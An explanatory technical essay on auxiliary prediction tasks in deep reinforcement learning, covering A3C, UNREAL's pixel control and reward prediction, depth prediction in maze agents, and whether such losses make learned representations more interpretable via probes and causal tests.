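# Auxiliary prediction tasks in deep reinforcement learning, and whether they make learned representations more interpretable

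## What an auxiliary task is, and what "interpretable" can mean

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to control an agent. The agent occasionally receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more of it. An auxiliary task is an extra prediction or control problem that the same network learns at the same time, such as predicting the next reward or the depth of the scene.

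Researchers add auxiliary tasks mainly because reward carries little information. Machado points out in the university lecture slides *CMPUT 628 Deep RL* that a few bits can encode the reward, while the observations contain much more information. An agent that learns from reward alone leaves most of that information unused. Whether the extra training also makes the network easier for people to understand is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on what "understand" means.

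### The agent and its network

At each time step the agent receives an observation, for instance an image from a game, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and the next observation. The policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. "State" here means the agent's summary of its experience so far, since a single image of a maze rarely shows everything that matters. The return is the sum of rewards from now on,

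$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes late rewards count for less. The value function $V(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it keeps to its present policy.

The 3D maze game Labyrinth, used in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), illustrates these terms. An apple gives a reward of 1. A portal gives 10 and sends the agent to a random place in the maze, so the best plan is to find the portal and keep returning to it. In a corridor next to the portal, the reward is zero but the value is high.

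The same paper introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), the algorithm on which the first well-known agents with auxiliary tasks were built. Successive frames from one game are similar, which tends to make training unstable. A3C therefore runs many copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the game, and all of them update one shared set of weights. The copies are in unrelated states at any moment, which decorrelates the training samples and stabilizes learning, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

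Each copy plays a short stretch, say 20 steps, and then looks back over it. For every state in the stretch it adds up the rewards that followed, and completes the sum with the network's own value estimate for the state where the stretch ended. This is the n-step return. For a state with $k$ steps left in the stretch it is

$$R^{(k)}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})$$

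Subtracting the value estimate for the earlier state gives the advantage, a measure of how much better things went than the network expected:

$$A_t = R^{(k)}_t - V(s_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the estimated values of the starting and final states are 3 and 4. The n-step return is 0.81 + 2.916 = 3.726, and the advantage is 0.726. The first action looks better than average, so training should make it more likely.

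Apart from constant factors, the A3C loss for one step has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} = -A_t \log \pi(a_t|s_t) + \big(R^{(k)}_t - V(s_t)\big)^2 - \beta H(\pi)$$

The first term is the policy loss, which treats $A_t$ as a constant and raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage while lowering that of the others. The squared term is the value loss, which moves the value estimate toward the n-step return $R^{(k)}_t$. In the last term, $H$ is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and $\beta$ sets the term's strength. Mnih and colleagues found that adding the entropy term improved exploration by keeping the policy from settling too early on a single action.

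One network computes both the policy and the value. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), an image of 84 by 84 pixels passes through two convolutional layers, which detect local visual patterns, and then through a fully connected layer of 256 units. The result enters an LSTM (long short-term memory) of 256 cells, along with the previous action and reward. An LSTM is a recurrent layer that carries information from one time step to the next, so the agent can remember something about a corridor it has already left. Two linear layers then compute the policy and the value from the LSTM's output.

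The representation consists of the activations of the shared layers, both convolutional and LSTM, but the literature uses the term loosely. Machado asks whether the representation is in the penultimate layer, at the point where the network splits into separate outputs, or across several layers, and leaves the question open. A measurement on one layer may not hold for another, so it matters which layer an experiment examined.

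### Adding the extra losses

To add an auxiliary task, a researcher attaches a small output network, the prediction head, to the representation and adds its error to the total:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{RL} + \sum_i \lambda_i \mathcal{L}_{aux,i}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is an auxiliary loss weight, the number that sets how strongly that task counts against the reinforcement learning loss. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective in this form and describe the mechanism: every head has parameters of its own, and the errors from all heads flow back into the shared encoder. Written out by parameter group, the arrangement looks like this:

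| Loss term | Shared layers | Policy and value outputs | Prediction head *i* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning loss | changes them | changes them | no effect |
| Auxiliary loss *i* | changes them | no effect | changes it |
| Auxiliary loss *i* behind a stop-gradient | no effect | no effect | changes it |

A stop-gradient blocks a loss from changing the layers below it, while the head still learns to predict from the representation. This is a useful control because it separates the effect of having a predictor from the effect of training the shared layers on the predictor's errors.

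The auxiliary loss can change the agent's behaviour only indirectly, by changing the shared layers, and only to the extent that the policy output depends on what changed there.

Real agents don't always fit the table. In UNREAL, the agent built by Jaderberg and colleagues, the reward-prediction head takes its input directly from the convolutional layers, so its errors never reach the LSTM. UNREAL also retrains its ordinary value output on stored experience, which adds a loss but no new head. Echchahed and Castro would not count this as an auxiliary task because they reserve the term for predictions with their own parameters.

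Echchahed and Castro note, among other limits of the method, that the weights need tuning and that there is no general guarantee the method helps. The auxiliary task has little effect if its weight is very small, but a very large weight may make the shared layers fit the auxiliary target and become less useful for earning reward.

Researchers normally discard the prediction heads after training, because the agent needs only the shared layers and the policy output to act. Jaderberg and colleagues state that their reward predictor serves only to shape the features. This let them train it on a skewed sample, in which rewarding moments made up half the cases, without biasing the policy or the value estimates. Researchers who want to inspect the predictions can keep the heads.

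### Prediction, control and planning

In an auxiliary prediction task, the target is a quantity already in the data, such as the next reward. The head predicts this quantity, and the loss measures the error.

In an auxiliary control task, the researcher defines a pseudo-reward, a signal other than the main task's reward, and a head learns how much of it each action would eventually bring. The best-known example is pixel control, in which the pseudo-reward is the amount of change in one patch of the image. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried rewarding the activation of the network's own hidden units. Only one policy can move the agent at a time, so the auxiliary policies, which never act in UNREAL, have to learn from experience that the main policy generated. This is called off-policy learning.

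A model for planning may also predict the next state, but the agent uses it to choose actions, by running it forward and comparing the predicted consequences of several actions. An agent with an auxiliary next-state predictor chooses its action without using the prediction. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguishes model-based methods, which learn the environment's transitions in order to plan, from auxiliary tasks, which serve to improve the representation or speed up optimisation. This distinction matters a lot for interpretability, because a planner's predictions enter into its decisions by construction, while any such link for an auxiliary head has to be established by experiment.

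### Where the idea came from

The idea long predates deep reinforcement learning. Roy traces it to Suddarth and Kergosien, who in 1990 gave a neural network extra targets, called "hints", to speed up learning on simple logical problems. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* also credits them and gives the usual rationale, that a network generalises better when several tasks share its hidden layers.

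*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) introduced a related idea in reinforcement learning. It proposed that a robot could store the knowledge it accumulates about its surroundings as a large collection of value functions. An ordinary value function predicts how much reward will follow, while a general value function predicts a quantity that the designer defines by specifying four things: a policy to follow, a pseudo-reward to add up, a rule for when to stop, and a final pseudo-reward on stopping. For example, to predict how many more moves a game will last, the designer sets the pseudo-reward to 1 per move and the final pseudo-reward to 0.

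Horde assigned each question to a separate learner, or "demon", and all the demons learned in parallel from one stream of robot experience. Prediction demons estimated what would happen under a given policy, and control demons learned the policy that would maximise their pseudo-reward, so Horde already separated auxiliary prediction from auxiliary control. Each demon had its own weights over a fixed set of hand-built binary features. The demons therefore shared no learned representation, and one demon's errors could not improve the features that another used. Five years later, UNREAL routed the errors into shared layers.

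Machado calls UNREAL the first to bring the idea into deep reinforcement learning through auxiliary tasks. It may not have been the first, since Jaderberg and colleagues, who introduced UNREAL, cite two other projects from 2016, one that predicted whether an enemy was on screen and one that predicted depth.

In Horde, Sutton and colleagues also made an early argument that an approximate value function has explicit semantics, because it estimates the answer to a precise question and is accurate to the extent that it matches the true answer. I think this argument is sound for a head's output, but it does not carry over to the hidden layers, where nobody has specified what any unit stands for.

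### Measuring efficiency and stability

Sample efficiency is how much performance an agent reaches for a given amount of experience. Jaderberg and colleagues measured it by counting the steps an agent needed to match the best score of plain A3C. Training can take less time without becoming more sample-efficient. Mnih and colleagues reported that A3C reached a reference score 12.5 times as fast with 16 parallel threads as with one, averaged over seven Atari games. But 16 threads also play far more frames per hour, which could explain the whole speedup.

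"Stability" covers several properties that can come apart:

- Spread over seeds: how much results differ between runs with identical settings but different random starting weights and random events.
- Spread over hyperparameters: how much results differ when the researcher changes settings such as the learning rate.
- Freedom from collapse: whether an agent that has begun to do well keeps its performance for the rest of training.

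Mnih and colleagues trained A3C on five Atari games with 50 different learning rates and random initialisations. A3C scored well across a wide range of learning rates, and almost no run within that range scored zero. They took this as a sign that the method does not collapse once it is learning. However, because the learning rate and starting weights changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects on the remaining variation in scores.

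Jaderberg and colleagues sorted the final scores of all runs in a hyperparameter sweep from best to worst and compared the resulting curves. An agent whose curve stays high for longer is less sensitive to its hyperparameters. Their main learning curves, however, average only the top three runs at each point in training, so they are decent evidence of what a well-tuned agent can reach but not of how a typical run performs.

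### Three senses of "interpretable"

Claims that an auxiliary loss makes an agent more interpretable tend to run together decodability, feature alignment and causal use.

Decodability is how accurately a named quantity, such as the agent's position, can be recovered from the representation. The standard instrument is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A researcher freezes the network, records its activations $z$ on many inputs, and fits

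$$y = Wz + b$$

so that $y$ matches the quantity of interest. Only $W$ and $b$ change during the fit. The probe is weak on purpose. *How to Probe* (2025) spells out the reasoning: a probe that can only take weighted sums has little capacity of its own, so its success must reflect what the frozen network already contains. A powerful nonlinear probe might work out the position for itself from raw visual detail. Even with a linear probe the score means little in isolation, and the comparison that counts is with the same probe on an agent that trained without the auxiliary loss.

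Feature alignment is the degree to which single units or directions each correspond to one nameable quantity. Decodability does not guarantee it. Suppose an agent has a position $p$ and a heading $h$, and two units hold $p + h$ and $p - h$. A linear probe recovers both quantities perfectly, since half the sum of the units is $p$ and half their difference is $h$, but each unit on its own is a mixture of the two. Feature alignment includes two properties that Echchahed and Castro discuss: disentanglement, where each factor of variation has its own part of the representation, and sparsity, where only a few features are active at once. They suggest that sparsity makes it easier to understand which features drive an agent's decisions. Sparsity does shorten the list of candidates, but a feature can be active without affecting the decision.

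Causal use is the demanding sense of "interpretable", because it requires that changing the encoded quantity inside the network changes the agent's action as expected. Researchers often start with a probe, since they can push the activations along the direction it finds. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites several projects that did this. But pushing the activations is a separate experiment, and it can fail even when the probe succeeded.

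A toy agent shows how. It stands in a corridor with a lamp that indicates on which side the reward lies. Its representation has two units: $\ell$, which is 1 if the lamp points right and −1 if it points left, and $p$, the agent's position in metres. The policy output computes a score of $2\ell + 0 \cdot p$ and converts it into a probability of going right. A linear probe with weights 0 and 1 reads the position without error, and each unit stands for exactly one thing, so the agent does as well as possible on both decodability and feature alignment. Now overwrite $p$, changing it from 1 to 9 while the lamp points right. The probability of going right was 0.88 and remains 0.88. The position is there for anyone to read, and the agent's actions ignore it. (With an LSTM the change might still surface some steps later, so a real experiment has to follow the subsequent actions as well.)

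Training with an auxiliary loss could easily produce an agent like this one. A loss for predicting position pushes the shared layers to encode position, but no term in the combined objective requires the policy output to depend on that encoding. If the prediction head is linear, it is in effect a linear probe whose training also changes the layers beneath it. A probe for the predicted quantity is therefore almost certain to score well if the auxiliary training worked, and its high score is little evidence of how the agent decides.

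## Controlled experiments on pixel control and reward prediction

Jaderberg and colleagues built UNREAL ("UNsupervised REinforcement and Auxiliary Learning") by adding three auxiliary losses to an A3C agent. They hypothesized that an agent able to control its future experiences flexibly could also achieve any goal it met. In their example, a baby that wants to see as much red as possible has to learn to pull a red toy closer, crawl towards it, or cry until a parent brings it, and these skills are useful for many other goals. The baby would not need these skills if it were only learning to reconstruct the red in its current view.

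The experiments on UNREAL and later agents that borrowed from it mostly measured scores and learning speed. Jaderberg and colleagues published a video showing the network's activations and auxiliary outputs, but they did not test whether the video helped anyone explain or predict what the agent did.

### How pixel control works

UNREAL takes the central 80 by 80 pixels of each frame and cuts them into a 20 by 20 grid of cells, each 4 by 4 pixels. With three colour channels, a cell holds 48 numbers. The cell's pseudo-reward is the mean absolute change in those numbers since the previous frame. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, and 12 of the 48 values change by 0.2 while the other 36 stay the same. The pseudo-reward is then

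$$\frac{12 \times 0.2 + 36 \times 0}{48} = 0.05$$

For every cell $c$ and action $a$, the prediction head estimates an action value $Q^{(c)}(s,a)$, the discounted sum of future change in the cell if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards acts to change that cell as much as possible. With 400 cells and, in Labyrinth, 17 actions, the head produces 6,800 estimates at each step. It is a deconvolutional network, which works roughly like a convolutional network in reverse, expanding the LSTM's output into a 7 by 7 map, then a 9 by 9 map, and finally the 20 by 20 grid.

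The head learns by n-step Q-learning, which resembles the n-step return in A3C except that the final term uses the best available action:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q^{(c)} = \Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r^{(c)}_{t+k} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q^{(c)}(s_{t+n}, a') - Q^{(c)}(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

If the cell's pseudo-rewards over three steps are 0.05, 0.02 and 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the cell's highest action value after those steps is 0.3, the target is 0.05 + 0.018 + 0 + 0.2187 = 0.2867. A head that estimated 0.25 was too low by 0.0367, and training raises its estimate. The target only approximates the greatest achievable change, because the main policy selected the actions in those three steps for its own objective, and only the last term assumes actions chosen to change the cell as much as possible.

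The head trains on data from a replay buffer that stores the agent's 2,000 most recent steps. Labyrinth runs at 60 frames per second and the agent repeats each action for four frames, so the buffer covers a little over two minutes of play. Every 20 steps, the agent makes its ordinary A3C update on the newest experience and trains the auxiliary tasks on samples from the buffer.

Feature control is the variant that rewards the activation of hidden units. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a separate auxiliary policy to activate each of the 2,592 units in the second convolutional layer as strongly as possible. Feature control is not part of the final UNREAL agent.

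### Reward prediction, value replay and the full loss

In reward prediction, the network receives three successive frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. The shared convolutional layers process each frame, and a small head with 128 hidden units combines the results into three probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the head gives the correct class. It is 0.22 if that probability is 0.8, and 2.3 if it is 0.1.

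In a maze where one step in a hundred brings a reward, a head that always predicts zero is right 99% of the time, so training does little to teach it what an apple looks like. UNREAL splits the buffer into rewarding and non-rewarding moments to get the skewed sample described earlier, in which always predicting zero is right only half the time.

For value function replay, UNREAL draws 20-step sequences from the buffer without oversampling rewarding ones. It varies where it cuts the sequence, so the same state can receive different n-step returns.

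The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{RL} + \lambda_{RP}\mathcal{L}_{RP} + \lambda_{VR}\mathcal{L}_{VR} + \lambda_{PC}\sum_{c=1}^{400} \mathcal{L}_Q^{(c)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the A3C loss, and RP, VR and PC stand for reward prediction, value replay and pixel control. Jaderberg and colleagues set $\lambda_{VR}$ and $\lambda_{RP}$ to 1. For each run they drew $\lambda_{PC}$ at random, between 0.01 and 0.1 in Labyrinth and between 0.0001 and 0.01 on Atari, where the amount of pixel change differs a lot from game to game. These numbers look small, but the pixel-control term is a sum over 400 cells, so a weight of 0.01 on the sum equals a weight of 4 on the average cell. Anyone who copies the weight into an implementation that averages over cells will get a much weaker auxiliary loss.

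### Results in Labyrinth and on Atari

The Labyrinth test covered 13 levels of fruit gathering, navigation in fixed mazes, navigation in mazes regenerated each episode, and laser tag. Scores are human-normalised, with 0% for a random player and 100% for an expert human. UNREAL raised the mean over levels from A3C's 54% to 87%, and the median from 45% to 92%. Jaderberg and colleagues mistakenly say the mean more than doubled, when only the median did and the mean rose by a factor of about 1.6.

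UNREAL also matched A3C's best score in about a tenth as many steps (a mean speed-up of 10 times, a median of 11, and 18 on one maze). A3C never learned one fruit-gathering level, so the speed-up there is undefined. These speed-ups are measured in game steps rather than computation, and UNREAL does additional training on replayed data for every 20 steps of play. They also depend on the target score. If A3C gains its last few points slowly, a slightly lower target could give a quite different speed-up.

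Jaderberg and colleagues trained versions of their agent with some of the losses removed to separate each loss's contribution. The middle columns below show their figures for Labyrinth, and the last column is the ratio of the two.

| Agent | Mean of the best three runs | Mean of all runs | All runs ÷ best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C + value replay | 57% | 29% | 0.51 |
| A3C + reward prediction | 72% | 38% | 0.53 |
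| A3C + reward prediction + value replay | 79% | 41% | 0.52 |
| A3C + pixel control | 81% | 45% | 0.56 |
| UNREAL (all three) | 87% | 53% | 0.61 |

Plain A3C scores 54% for its best three runs. Pixel control alone adds 27 points, reward prediction alone adds 18, and value replay alone adds 3. The small effect of value replay suggests that the other gains do not come merely from training on old data as well as new. The full agent gains 33 points, less than the sum of the tasks' separate gains, so their benefits presumably overlap.

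On 57 Atari games, UNREAL reached a mean of 880% of human performance and a median of 250%. Pixel control contributed very little to the mean, since the agent with only reward prediction and value replay already averaged 861%. A single game can also change the mean a lot. Jaderberg and colleagues list the best UNREAL agent's score on each game, with a mean of 1,453% and a median of 331%. Its score of 20,572% on James Bond alone contributes about 361 percentage points to that mean. It scored 0% on Enduro and Venture.

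### What the best runs leave out

The headline Labyrinth and Atari figures are the top-three averages described earlier, which can be far from a typical run's score. Suppose two methods each have 45 runs with normally distributed scores averaging 40, but the standard deviation is 10 for the first method and 20 for the second. The best three runs would average about 59 for the first and about 77 for the second, so the second would look far better even though its typical run is no better.

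The variants rank in the same order whether one averages the best three runs or all of them, so UNREAL's advantage does not come from selecting the best runs. The scores themselves change a great deal, though. UNREAL averaged 53% across all its runs, about the same as the average of plain A3C's best three runs.

The claim that auxiliary tasks make training more robust rests on the sorted curves described earlier. Jaderberg and colleagues drew learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.005 and entropy weights between 0.0005 and 0.01. They summarise each curve by the area under it, which is the average score over the sweep, so a method can gain area by scoring higher everywhere without being any less sensitive to its settings. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this by comparing the average run with the best three. UNREAL's average run reached 61% of the score of its best three, against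 51% for the agent with value replay alone. This is some evidence of reduced sensitivity, but a typical run still scores far below a good one.

Each of the 45 runs had its own random settings and seed, so the sweep cannot fully separate their effects. Jaderberg and colleagues argue that seeds mattered little because runs with similar settings ended with similar scores. They found one notable exception among the UNREAL runs and traced it to $\lambda_{PC}$, which differed widely between the runs concerned. Pixel control therefore adds a setting that a researcher can get wrong.

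### Controlling, predicting or reconstructing pixels

Jaderberg and colleagues then asked whether learning to control the image is better than simply modelling it. They trained A3C with one of three extra losses:

- reconstructing the input image
- predicting the immediate change in the input, the quantity that pixel control uses as its pseudo-reward
- pixel control itself

They retuned the learning rate and the auxiliary loss weight for every method on each level and plotted the best five settings. They report testing on three maze levels, but the plots in the conference version name only two distinct mazes.

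Pixel control did best, change prediction came next, and reconstruction did worst. Reconstruction sped up early learning but left the agent with lower final scores than plain A3C, which shows that an auxiliary task can hurt final performance. Feature control, tested on one of the mazes, was only slightly worse than pixel control.

Jaderberg and colleagues' proposed explanation is that reconstruction makes the network concentrate on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. This is plausible, because an apple at the end of a corridor covers only a handful of pixels, and a network can reconstruct the image almost perfectly while missing it. But they did not test the explanation, for example by measuring whether the reconstructing agent's representation held less information about apples.

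Pixel control may not avoid the problem either. It gives equal weight to every cell, and many of Labyrinth's walls have animated textures that shimmer regardless of what the agent does. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises the related concern that weighting the pixel-control loss too heavily could bias the features towards whatever changes most and so indirectly draw the agent to highly random states.

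The 2016 comparison of pixel control with change prediction does not show which aspect of "control" helped, because the two tasks differ in at least three ways. Pixel control estimates change over many future steps, makes a separate estimate for each action, and assumes that the agent will go on to maximise the change.

### Pixel control in larger agents

Researchers soon added pixel control to agents much larger than A3C. *IMPALA* (2018) introduced a design in which many copies of the agent play and send their experience to a central learner. One of its tests trained a single network on all of DMLab-30, a set of 30 levels from DeepMind Lab, the public version of Labyrinth. IMPALA averaged 49.4% of human performance, with each level capped at 100%, against 23.8% for an A3C agent with a similarly deep network.

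Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, first improved this agent without any auxiliary task. A richer set of actions raised its score on the training levels to 60.6%. Adding PopArt, which rescales the learning updates for each level so that levels with large rewards do not dominate, raised the score to 73.5%.

Hessel and colleagues then added pixel control to the PopArt agent, dividing the wider DMLab images into 18 by 24 cells and using a discount factor of 0.9. With pixel control, the agent took about 2 billion frames to match the final score that the PopArt agent had reached after 10 billion. Pixel control also improved IMPALA without PopArt, so its benefit did not depend on PopArt's rescaling. It added little computation, partly because only the central learner computes the prediction head, which the copies that play the game don't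 use.

This is decent evidence that the 2016 finding carries over to a stronger agent, but there were only three repetitions, and the replication is not fully independent because some of the researchers had also worked on UNREAL or at the same company. The frame counts also leave out most of the tuning, because each repetition trained eight agents in parallel and adjusted their hyperparameters during training, but the count covers only one of them.

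*V-MPO* (2019) kept pixel control in its DMLab-30 agent and compared it with the pixel-control version of the PopArt agent. Pixel control was by then standard on this benchmark, and because both agents used it, the comparison doesn't measure its effect. Outside this line of work, *Vision-based Navigation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combined UNREAL's tasks with further tasks for visual navigation in A2C, a variant of A3C that trains on batches of experience, and released the code.

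Reward prediction was less prominent in later work. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) compared it with depth prediction in two 3D environments that required no navigation skills, and found no major difference.

### Tests against stronger competitors

*Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains a more careful test of pixel control on DMLab-30, with 16 runs per method and 95% confidence intervals. The base agent was again PopArt-IMPALA, now with a larger network. One competitor was Simcore DRAW, a generative model that trains the agent's recurrent layers to produce the images it will see up to 20 steps later, given the actions in between. These are human-normalised scores, without the cap, on a selection of levels:

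| Level | No auxiliary task | Pixel control | Simcore DRAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find goals behind obstacles, large map | 72.5 ± 3.8 | 79.9 ± 2.5 | 78.9 ± 2.1 |
| Find objects, large map | 93.3 ± 3.1 | 97.5 ± 1.5 | 102.1 ± 1.3 |
| Laser tag, one opponent, large map | 101.3 ± 4.3 | 112.4 ± 4.6 | 111.7 ± 2.2 |
| Foraging on a fixed large map | 41.7 ± 3.1 | 39.4 ± 2.0 | 49.6 ± 4.1 |
| Recognising repeated images | 52.2 ± 0.3 | 52.2 ± 0.3 | 52.1 ± 0.3 |

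Pixel control helped on all eight exploration levels, by 1 to about 7 points. On some other levels it made no difference, and on a few its average was slightly lower. These gains are far smaller than those reported in 2016. The most likely reason is that the baseline's larger network and better-scaled updates leave less for an auxiliary loss to improve, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

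Simcore DRAW beat pixel control on the overall score, which counts against a broad reading of the 2016 explanation, in which any loss on pixels hurts. The loss that failed in 2016 reconstructed the input, whereas Simcore DRAW predicted later images from the agent's actions, using a much stronger generative model. Even so, *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* gives much the same explanation as Jaderberg and colleagues for why pixel losses may struggle, which is that they can overlook small details that matter for the task.

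In the same comparison, auxiliary tasks gave at most minimal improvements when an agent learned 57 Atari games together. The paper suggests this may be because an Atari screen shows nearly everything the agent needs, while in a maze the agent must remember what it has seen.

An interesting alternative to pixel control is to predict targets that have no meaning. In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) trained agents to predict randomly chosen features of the image. On Atari, they cut each image into 16 patches and combined the pixels in each patch into one number using fixed random weights. The basic prediction target was the absolute change in that number from one frame to the next. They generated many questions about these changes, each with its own random sequence of actions, such as how much patch 3 will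 change over the next few steps if the agent goes left and then fires.

In a comparison using A2C agents with five seeds each, random predictions matched or beat pixel control across 49 Atari games and beat it substantially across 12 DeepMind Lab levels. Random targets also did well in the DMLab-30 experiments of 2020, where an agent that predicted fixed random projections of its future observations learned slightly more slowly than one with pixel control but finished with the same score.

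Zheng and colleagues also used a stop-gradient to block the reinforcement learning loss from the shared layers, so that only the auxiliary loss trained them and the policy relied on features that reward had never shaped. With random predictions as the auxiliary task, such an agent still outperformed ordinary A2C on Atari, but with pixel control it did not. Pixel control is evidently a useful supplement to reward in some environments, but it was less effective on its own.

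A further experiment offers evidence on why pixel control outperformed change prediction in the 2016 comparison. On six Atari games, with the reinforcement learning loss still blocked from the shared layers, Zheng and colleagues removed one feature of the random predictions at a time. One-step predictions did worst in every game, and predictions that were not conditioned on the agent's actions did consistently worse than those that were. None of these predictions involves maximising anything, so longer horizons and conditioning on actions may explain much of pixel control's advantage, and control itself may explain little. This is only a reasonable conjecture, because the games and agents differ from those used in 2016.

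Predicting randomly weighted sums of pixels helped the agent at least as much as pixel control did, even though these sums have no meaning that a person could identify. A rise in score from a sensible auxiliary task is therefore not evidence that the representation has become organised around quantities that a person would recognise.

### Whether agents still use it

Pixel control was still the leading self-supervised method on DMLab-30 in 2020, but by 2025 it was mostly of historical interest. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, lists UNREAL among the very first attempts at auxiliary tasks designed specifically for reinforcement learning. It then covers newer objectives, including DBC, which trains the representation to keep what matters for the task and drop visual distractions, and SPR, a form of self-prediction. Agents from 2025 or 2026 that train with pixel control are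 hard to find, although a laboratory could easily use such a loss without reporting it.

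## Controlled experiments on predicting depth and other scene properties

UNREAL's auxiliary losses use only the agent's own images, actions and rewards. A simulator contains much more information, such as the distance to every visible surface and the identity of every object. Researchers can use this information as privileged targets, which the agent learns to predict but never receives as input. Depth and visible enemies have plain meanings, unlike the random sums of pixels that Zheng and colleagues used, so predicting them seems more likely to produce a representation that people can interpret. However, the experiments again mostly measured scores and learning speed.

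### A maze agent that predicts depth

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues trained A3C agents in five Labyrinth mazes. As in the Labyrinth game described earlier, an apple is worth 1 point and the goal 10, and reaching the goal sends the agent to a new starting place. In the two static mazes, the goal never moves. In the two random-goal mazes, it moves at the start of each episode, so the agent does best by finding it once and remembering where it is. In the fifth, the I-maze, the goal is in one of four alcoves, also chosen at the start of each episode.

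Mirowski and colleagues' agent, Nav A3C, stacks two LSTM layers on top of the convolutional layers. The first LSTM also receives the last reward. The second also receives the agent's velocity and last action, and it feeds the policy and value outputs. Mirowski and colleagues guessed that the first layer might learn to associate rewards with views and pass these associations to the second as context.

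To make the depth target, they cropped the simulator's depth map and shrank it to 4 by 16 pixels. Each pixel holds a number from 0 to 255 that rises with distance. They divided each number by 255, raised the result to the tenth power, and sorted it into one of eight bands with boundaries at 0.05, 0.175, 0.3, 0.425, 0.55, 0.675 and 0.8. For example, a raw value of 230 becomes 0.356, which is in the fourth band. Every raw value up to 188 falls in the first band, so the other seven bands cover only the far end of the scale, from 189 to 255.

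For each of the 64 pixels, a prediction head with 128 hidden units outputs a probability for every band. The loss has the same form as in UNREAL's reward prediction. If the true band of pixel $j$ is $b_j$, it is

$$\ell_j = -\log p_j(b_j)$$

Mirowski and colleagues attached this head to either the convolutional layers (D1) or the top LSTM (D2). D2's errors pass back through the LSTMs to the convolutional layers, so they train both.

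A further head on the top LSTM predicts loop closure, meaning that the agent has returned to a place it visited earlier in the episode. To produce the labels, the researchers added up the agent's velocity over time to get its position $p_t$. The label $l_t$ is 1 if two conditions hold:

- $p_t$ is within 1 maze square of an earlier position.
- At some moment in between, the agent was at least 2 squares away from $p_t$.

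Without the second condition nearly every step would count as a loop closure, because the agent is always close to where it was a moment ago. If the head gives a probability $q_t$ of loop closure, its loss is

$$\ell_t = -l_t \log q_t - (1-l_t)\log(1-q_t)$$

Of the two targets, only depth is really privileged. The loop closure labels come from the velocity, which Nav A3C receives anyway.

The complete loss is

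$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{RL} + \lambda_{D1}\mathcal{L}_{D1} + \lambda_{D2}\mathcal{L}_{D2} + \lambda_{L}\mathcal{L}_{L}$$

For each run, Mirowski and colleagues drew $\lambda_{D1}$ from 3.33, 10 and 33, and drew $\lambda_{D2}$ and $\lambda_L$ from 1, 3.33 and 10. Unlike UNREAL, the agent trains its auxiliary heads on the current frame and needs no replay buffer.

### How much depth prediction helped

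The table gives the area under the learning curve, which rises with both learning speed and final score. Each value averages the best 5 of 64 runs with randomly drawn hyperparameters.

| Maze | No auxiliary task | Reward prediction | Depth from convolutional layers (D1) | Depth from top LSTM (D2) | Both depth heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze | 143.3 | 128.2 | 196.7 | 203.5 | 197.2 |
| Static 1 (small) | 60.1 | 86.9 | 103.2 | 104.3 | 100.3 |
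| Static 2 (large) | 59.9 | 100.6 | 153.1 | 157.6 | 151.6 |
| Random Goal 1 (small) | 45.5 | 54.4 | 57.6 | 71.1 | 63.2 |
| Random Goal 2 (large) | 37.0 | 68.3 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 75.1 |

Predicting depth from the top LSTM increased the area under the learning curve by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Agents trained this way reached 125% and 116% of a professional game player's score in the two static mazes, and 91% and 59% in the two random-goal mazes.

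It is uncertain how much of this gain comes from depth prediction, because the agents in the first two columns also clipped their rewards (capped large ones), and the agents with depth prediction did not. The clipped agents also seem to come from an earlier round of experiments, in which each update covered 100 steps instead of 50 or 75.

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* allows a cleaner comparison for two of the mazes, because it also includes an agent that clipped its rewards and predicted both loop closures and depth, with depth predicted from the convolutional layers. This agent's area was 169.7 in the I-maze and 62.5 in Random Goal 2, compared with 143.3 and 37.0 for the agent that clipped its rewards but had no auxiliary task. So the auxiliary losses helped when both agents clipped their rewards, but the improvement was only about half the gap in the table. The rest could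 come from clipping, the position of the depth head, or the other settings.

The position of the depth head mattered most in the random-goal mazes, where D2 was 23 to 24% better than D1. In the static mazes, D2 was barely better. The random-goal mazes demand memory, so training the recurrent layers on depth may have helped, although nobody tested this directly. Using both depth heads was worse than using D2 alone in every maze, which suggests that an extra loss can interfere with a better one. Adding loop closure to the two heads raised the area by only 1 to 4.5 points, still below D2 alone.

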